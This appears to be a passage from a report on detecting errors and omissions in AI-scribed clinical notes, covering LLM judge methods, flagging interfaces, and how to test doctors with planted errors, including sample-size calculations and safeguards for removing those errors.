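The researchers built pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 of the pairs they tested, the faulty note was missing a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one. They measured how often each of eight versions of a judge rated the faulty note below the correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. The versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

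In practice, the judge gets one note and no correct note to compare it with. The judge version that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking explicitly about completeness, combining eight answers and rewriting the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector. These changes mostly affected how often the judge flagged both kinds of note.

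The proposed explanation is that a false statement gives the model some text to compare with the transcript, while an omission gives it none. This led to a method that replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones:

1. List the clinically important facts in the transcript without looking at the note.
2. Remove duplicates and unsupported facts, then grade the rest by how much their absence could matter.
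3. Check whether the note contains each fact.
4. Flag the note if a critical fact is absent.

For the example note, the list would include the rash after penicillin, and the third step would find that the note doesn't mention it. The method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt that followed a similar procedure and gave the model room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note ($0.046 against $0.45) but returned only a score, whereas the longer method returns the missing fact and a quote from the transcript.

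Giving an ordinary judge the list helped less than checking each fact separately. In a test on some of the same pairs, the list raised the judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, while separate checks scored 0.79. Averaging the separate answers lost information, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, compared with 20.6% for the rule about critical facts.

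The four-step method performed differently on real notes from the census, where it flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission but also 22.4% of notes with no confirmed error. If 15 of every 100 notes had an omission, roughly the rate in the census, the method would flag about eight of them and 19 of the other 85. Some of those 19 might have smaller gaps that the strict census did not count. When the method flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it correctly identified the missing fact about three-quarters of the time.

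The hardest omissions to catch were facts missing from one part of the note but present elsewhere. The four-step method caught none of the 57 in the test, and the single prompt caught four. These omissions can matter to patients because a later prescriber who reads only the allergy list will miss the penicillin rash if it appears only in the history. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

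People may not share the machines' weakness. The paper cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted omissions and factual errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each. They did not have the source document beside them, so better access to it might help.

### Marking the source

An interface can show an omission by highlighting the transcript passage that the note leaves out, since the note itself has no text to highlight. The doctor would see the patient's sentence about penicillin in colour beside a note that doesn't mention it. The four-step method already supplies these passages.

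The main difficulty is that a good note leaves out much of a conversation. A simpler method in the judge study listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them, including 98.7% of the complete notes. When the researchers extended their own rule from critical facts to less important ones, it caught 59.0% of notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes. Marks on the source therefore need a threshold based on harm, just as marks on the note do.

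Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, describe how a source page can expose an omission in an AI answer. One of them searched for the chance of having twins at different ages, and Google's AI answer gave surprisingly high rates for women over 35. The source page showed that the rates applied only to women using assisted reproduction, and that they were even higher for women under 35 in that group. The numbers were right but misleading without this context. The searcher noticed the omission because the link opened the page at the quoted passage, with the missing context nearby.

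Glassman and colleagues warn that software for finding omissions will also make mistakes. They prefer an interface that shows the full source and emphasises important words while keeping the rest legible, so that readers can still find anything the software missed. Such an interface could make the transcript beside a clinical note quicker to read, but it can't replace the note.

### Asking for required items

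A short list of required items applies the same principle as the four-step method. The doctor can answer a specific question such as "What did the patient say about allergies?" by checking the recording, but wouldn't know where to start with "Is anything missing?" An empty line labelled "Allergies" also gives the interface something to mark. Based on the census, the list could also include current medicines and doses, the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, and whether each test was done or only planned.

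The answer has to come from the recording, because a completed field can still be wrong. In one census consultation, the patient's reply about allergies was inaudible and the scribe entered an aspirin allergy. An interface that only checked whether the field was filled in would have missed the error.

Fixed lists also miss whatever their designers did not anticipate. For example, one clinician in the census told a patient to stay away from work, and the note left this out. A list generated from each transcript would cover more of these cases, but designers would need to be careful about how long it is and how it is used. A judge that answered about 25 generated questions per consultation flagged 67.7% of notes with omissions, but also 50.9% of complete notes. These results come from machines, so we can only infer that such lists would help human reviewers.

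### Sampling unmarked text

The doctor could also check a few unmarked claims at random. Under the sensitive setting described earlier, a note has about 88 unmarked claims, of which 0.6 are wrong on average. Checking five would find an error in about one note in 29. At 20 seconds per check, the doctor would spend about 49 minutes to find each error this way, compared with less than two minutes for each error among the flagged claims.

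Sampling is more useful for monitoring the detector. If a hospital checked five unmarked claims in each of 400 notes, it should find about 14 errors. Finding 40 would suggest that the detector had gotten worse or that the scribe had begun to make different errors. The hospital could give this work to someone other than the doctors, since people who check many correct claims in a row tend to become less ready to report an error. It could also monitor omissions by picking random passages from the transcript and checking whether the note covers the important ones.

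### Explaining what no mark means

An interface can state that unmarked text may still be wrong. Adding this warning takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In one experiment, Kneusel and Mozer told participants that the restaurant they were looking for might be outside the boxes. Everyone who saw boxes received this warning, so its effect is unknown.

Müller and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. People may not have known that a correct verdict could come with a misplaced box, in which case a warning should help. Or they may have been saving effort, because searching 80 other bars is much harder than checking one, and a warning would do little about that. Similarly, telling the doctor "Unmarked text may be wrong" would do little, since it leaves about 88 claims to check. "This software does not look for missing allergies" at least gives the doctor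 something specific to look for.

Changing when the marks appear may work better. Kneusel and Mozer cite a 2004 study in which marks impaired radiologists' performance when shown together with the image, but had little effect when shown after a first interpretation. An interface could similarly hide its flags until the doctor has read the note once. The doctor would then read "lungs clear" before any colour drew attention elsewhere, but would have to go through the flagged claims a second time. The delay might also remove some of the flags' benefit, since the later marks in the study had little effect in either direction.

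## Testing an interface with planted errors

A hospital that hides its flags until the doctor has read the note cannot tell from ordinary use whether doctors now find more errors, because nobody knows how many errors the notes contained. A tester can solve this problem by planting known errors in documents and counting how many of them reviewers find with each display.

### Choosing documents and errors

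The tester should choose real documents of the kind the reviewers handle at work, without looking at the detector's output, and check every claim against the source before the test to find the errors already there. For QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues kept only texts in which XCOMET marked between 3 and 20 errors and no more than 30% of the words. This kept the work manageable, but XCOMET was also one of the detectors they were testing, and the filter excluded texts with no marks or far too many, where a display could do the most harm.

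The planted errors should vary in kind and severity. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers, but its errors would also suit tests of human reviewers. For example, the researchers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5, and rewrote a claim that a method performed about as well as others to say that it surpassed them all. They also reversed conclusions and trends. In a clinical note, the tester could change a dose, replace "slightly better" with "resolved" or delete a "no".

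Results for each kind of planted error belong in the test report, because an average can hide large differences. In QE4PE, three of the four wrong acronyms were missed by all six translators who worked without highlights, but five of the six corrected a title that the researchers had translated too literally.

Planted errors can also look artificial. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into research papers, and human raters judged 50 of them. The raters said 34% did not fit with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer who notices the poor fit may find the planted error without checking anything. The best errors to plant are therefore ones that the same AI scribe really made, which a hospital can collect from audits.

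Real errors also give the detector a fairer test. If the scribe wrote "5 mg" and the tester types "10 mg" over it, an uncertainty score based on the scribe's token probabilities will probably be high, because the scribe gave "5 mg" a higher probability. An error that the scribe generated may get a much lower score. The dropout highlights in QE4PE may have marked every planted error because the translation model had not generated those words. If there are too few real errors, the tester can place the flags by hand, at the rates the detector achieves on real documents.

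### What a test might contain

Suppose each doctor reviews eight notes of 100 claims, with the recordings available. At the strict setting described earlier, the detector flags half of the wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones. The eight notes could then contain:

| Item | Number | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim with a flag | 4 | "10 mg" instead of "5 mg" | Whether flags help doctors find errors |
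| Wrong claim without a flag | 4 | "Lungs clear" with no examination | Whether flags draw attention away from other errors |
| Omission | 4 | No mention of the penicillin rash | Whether doctors notice missing facts |
| Correct claim with a flag | 16 | "Knee pain for three weeks" | Whether flags lead doctors to change correct text |

The display should flag each wrong claim for half of the doctors and not for the other half. Otherwise, doctors might catch more of the flagged errors only because those errors are easier to spot.

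The eight wrong claims make up 1% of the text, which is close to the rate in real notes. A test with more errors would be quicker, but it would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real notes. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Some notes should have no planted error and others two or three, so that doctors don't learn to stop after finding one.

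### Comparing the display with unmarked text and perfect marks

One group of reviewers should use the display, and another should see the same text without marks. Where possible, a third group should see *perfect marks*, which flag every wrong claim and nothing else. No detector could do better than perfect marks, so the third group's results show how much a better detector could help.

A tester who planted the errors knows exactly where they are, and so can also test reviewers with perfect marks. Suppose doctors find 50% of the wrong claims in unmarked notes and 65% with the display. If perfect marks raise the figure only to 70%, a flawless detector would add just five points, and the hospital should look for other obstacles, such as recordings that are slow to search. If perfect marks raise it to 95%, the detector is the main obstacle. The consensus highlights in QE4PE served as an imperfect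 upper limit of this kind, because they missed some of the planted errors.

When people answer a question before they see the AI's advice, the tester can calculate a different upper limit on their scores without testing another group. To calculate this limit, Bo and colleagues counted a logic question as correct if either the person's first answer or the advice was correct. People who always chose the better of the two would have scored 62.1%, but the participants scored 46.1%.

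Reviewers also differ in speed and care, which can distort a comparison between small groups. Sarti and colleagues timed their translators in a preliminary round, ranked them as fast, average or slow, and assigned one translator of each speed to each display in each language. After the main test, all the translators edited some texts without highlights, which showed how each person normally worked.

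### What to record

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Errors found inside flags | Flagged errors that the reviewer notices, and those they correct |
| Errors found outside flags | Unflagged errors that the reviewer notices, and those they correct |
| Omissions found | Missing facts that the reviewer restores |
| Correct text wrongly changed | Correct claims that the reviewer deletes or makes wrong, inside and outside flags |
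| Time | Minutes per document and per corrected error |
| Evidence opened | Share of flagged and unflagged claims whose source the reviewer opens |
| Confidence | How sure the reviewer is when right, and how sure when wrong |

A test needs to count noticed errors and corrected errors separately, because a doctor may see that "10 mg" is wrong and replace it with another wrong dose. These counts also provide the equivalents of RSR and RLR for notes.

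Questions about trust and preference cannot replace these counts, because reviewers don't know which errors they missed. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, word shading made people agree with the AI more often, but in the final questionnaire they did not rate the system significantly differently from people who saw no scores. One participant reported checking answers carefully on the web and being very confident in them, but got only half right, which is no better than guessing.

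Reviewers can work carefully even when they have a low opinion of a display. Some QE4PE translators said they had ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because some errors weren't highlighted. This would lower the display's score in a satisfaction survey, although reviewers of unmarked text should check every sentence.

### Do flags find errors or provoke edits?

If translators change many highlighted words, the highlights may have found errors, or they may have prompted people to change text they would otherwise have left alone. Sarti and colleagues separated these effects by projecting the highlights onto the edits of translators who never saw them:

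1. One group edits the translation without highlights.
2. Software lays the highlights from another group's display over the first group's edits.
3. The researchers compare how much of the highlighted text each group changed.

They also compared the rate of editing inside the highlights with the rate outside them. A ratio of 2 means that translators changed highlighted characters twice as often as other characters. These are the results for translations from English into Italian:

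| Highlights | Highlighted text changed by people who saw them | Same text changed by people who did not | Ratio when seen | Ratio when not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 37% | 18% | 4.62 | 6.00 |
| Dropout | 25% | 11% | 2.27 | 2.75 |
| Detector | 28% | 14% | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Random words | – | 6% | – | 1.20 |

Translators who never saw the highlights still changed the highlighted text about three to six times as often as the rest, so the highlights fell largely on text that people wanted to change anyway. For random highlights, this ratio was slightly above 1 because both the highlights and the edits were more common in social media posts than in medical abstracts.

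However, the Italian translators who could see the highlights changed about twice as much of the highlighted text as those who couldn't. They also changed more of the unmarked text. Dividing the editing rates by the ratios gives about 8% to 14% of unmarked text changed with highlights visible, and 3% to 4% without. Seeing the highlights may have made translators more willing to edit everything, although personal habits could again explain much of the difference. The Dutch translators' edits were more concentrated in the highlighted text when they could see the highlights.

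The method cannot show whether the extra edits were improvements. It also undervalues a detector that marks errors people usually overlook, because nobody in the unmarked group will have fixed them. Planted errors solve both problems. If doctors who see flags change 20% of the flagged claims that are correct, and doctors who don't see flags change 2% of the same claims, the flags are causing needless edits. If doctors fix 80% of the flagged errors with flags and 50% of the same errors without them, the flags are also helping doctors catch errors.

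### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose doctors find 50% of planted errors without marks, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 65%. It wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent judgements per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

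The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. A judgement here is one doctor finding or missing one planted error.

Eight judgements by one doctor are correlated, because a careful doctor will tend to find most of the errors and a hurried one will tend to miss them. With *m* errors per reviewer and a correlation of *ρ* between one reviewer's judgements, the test needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. For eight errors and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as many, or about 400 per group.

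| Planted errors per reviewer | Judgements per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 267 | 67 |
| 8 | About 400 | About 50 |
| 20 | About 800 | About 40 |

Going from eight errors to 20 would more than double each doctor's work but reduce the number of doctors needed by only about ten per group. The hospital also needs enough doctors for each question it wants to answer. Each doctor sees only four unflagged errors, so detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of those errors found takes 67 doctors per group.

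Villavicencio and colleagues used the same correlation and power, with eight questions per person, and calculated a minimum of 45 people per group. They recruited 275 people, of whom 83 failed screening or attention checks, leaving 192. QE4PE had six translators per display. Under the same assumptions, it would have needed about 39 per display to detect a rise from 44% to 60% across its 13 planted errors.

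A hospital with fewer doctors can have each one use both displays on different notes, in random order, so that differences between doctors largely cancel out. With four errors under each display, about 34 doctors in total would be enough, instead of 100 in two separate groups. This assumes the display helps all doctors about equally and that using one display doesn't change how they work with the other.

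Testing fifty doctors on the same eight errors also reveals little about other errors. It is better to plant a larger pool of errors, give each doctor a different selection, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between errors as well as between people.

### Monitoring after launch

Doctors may use a display differently after three months than they did in the test. The software can record precision, the time doctors spend on each flag and the share of flags they dismiss every week.

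Precision can't be measured from the doctors' responses alone, because a doctor who presses "correct" every time makes a good detector look useless. Suppose precision is 20%, so a careful doctor dismisses 80% of flags. If dismissals rise to 95%, the detector may have become worse, or doctors may have stopped checking. Someone else should check a sample of the dismissed flags to find out which. If precision is still 20% and doctors are correcting only real errors, about 16% of the dismissed flags will mark errors.

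The time a doctor spends on each flag helps in the same way. If the linked passage takes six seconds to play and the doctor closes the flag after two, the doctor has at best relied on memory.

Testers know where the planted errors are, so they can measure how many a reviewer catches. Airports have long used a similar method to test security screeners. In *threat image projection*, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags.

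Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 planted images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

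If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and 3% contain a planted error, collecting 125 results for that doctor takes about 208 working days. Planted errors are therefore a poor way to rank doctors from month to month, assuming doctors differ as much as screeners do. But a hospital with 50 doctors would collect about 300 results in ten working days, enough to notice a large drop in the group's performance.

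Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to catch people trying to smuggle real prohibited items through in a covert test. But the planted images were easier to find than the real items, so the scores overstated how well screeners would do against a real threat. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%, because scores that high make most screeners hard to tell apart. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image.

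Planted images in X-ray baggage screening can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to recognize these signs of a planted image instead of the threat itself.

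Planting errors may not make people better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments that compared inserting test cases with having two people read every image. The test cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but there was no convincing evidence that they helped people distinguish tumours from healthy tissue. Measuring performance is the stronger reason to keep planting errors.

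### Removing planted errors

A planted error that stays in a medical record could injure someone. The European Union (2023) airport rules offer a model for preventing this. The system must give no hint of a planted image until the screener responds to it or misses it. It must then show a message together with the image, and the message must stay on the screen until the screener clears it. If the system uses images of whole fictitious bags, it should also avoid showing a screener the same one twice within 12 months.

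In April 2006, that message failed to appear during a test at Atlanta's airport. Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that the software normally announced each test after a short delay. Without the announcement, staff searched for a suspicious device that did not exist. Security checkpoints closed for two hours, affecting at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown*.

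Fictitious documents are safer than altered real ones. When Evans and colleagues added mammograms to a hospital's screening work, they gave them false names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. A translation agency could use fictitious documents in the same way. A doctor, however, would recognise a note about a consultation that never took place. To test doctors during their normal work, the hospital has to alter a copy of a genuine note, with several safeguards:

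- The correct draft stays in the record system, and the error exists only in the copy on the doctor's screen.
- When the doctor tries to sign, the software reveals the error, whether or not the doctor found it, and restores the correct text.
- The software blocks any prescription, letter or signature until the doctor has confirmed the restored version.
- If the testing software fails, the doctor sees the correct draft.

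Even so, a doctor might act on a wrong dose before signing, for example by reading it to a pharmacist over the phone, so the most dangerous errors belong in separate test sessions.

### Signs of failure and what to change

| Sign | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors dismiss flags within a second or two, including flags on planted errors | Alarm fatigue | Raise the cut-off and group repeated flags |
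| Doctors open flagged claims but leave the errors in place | The evidence is missing or hard to interpret | Link to the exact passage and show what it says about the claim |
| Doctors find fewer unflagged errors than they do in unmarked notes | Flags draw attention away from other text | Show flags after a first reading, and require checks of dangerous details |
| Doctors change many correct claims that carry flags | Doctors read a flag as a verdict | Label it "check this" and show the evidence beside it |
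| Perfect marks work much better than the display | The detector misses errors or flags too much correct text | Improve the detector before changing the colours |
| Perfect marks work no better than unmarked text | Doctors lack the time, knowledge or evidence to check | Allow more time or give them better access to the source |
| Doctors miss omissions under every display | Nothing directs them to missing facts | Add a short list of required items |
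| Precision falls after a software update | Old scores no longer mean the same thing | Set the cut-off again on newly checked notes |
| Doctors find nearly all planted errors, but audits still find real ones | The planted errors are too easy | Replace them with errors from the audits |

After each change, the hospital should repeat the test with new errors, because doctors may remember the old ones.
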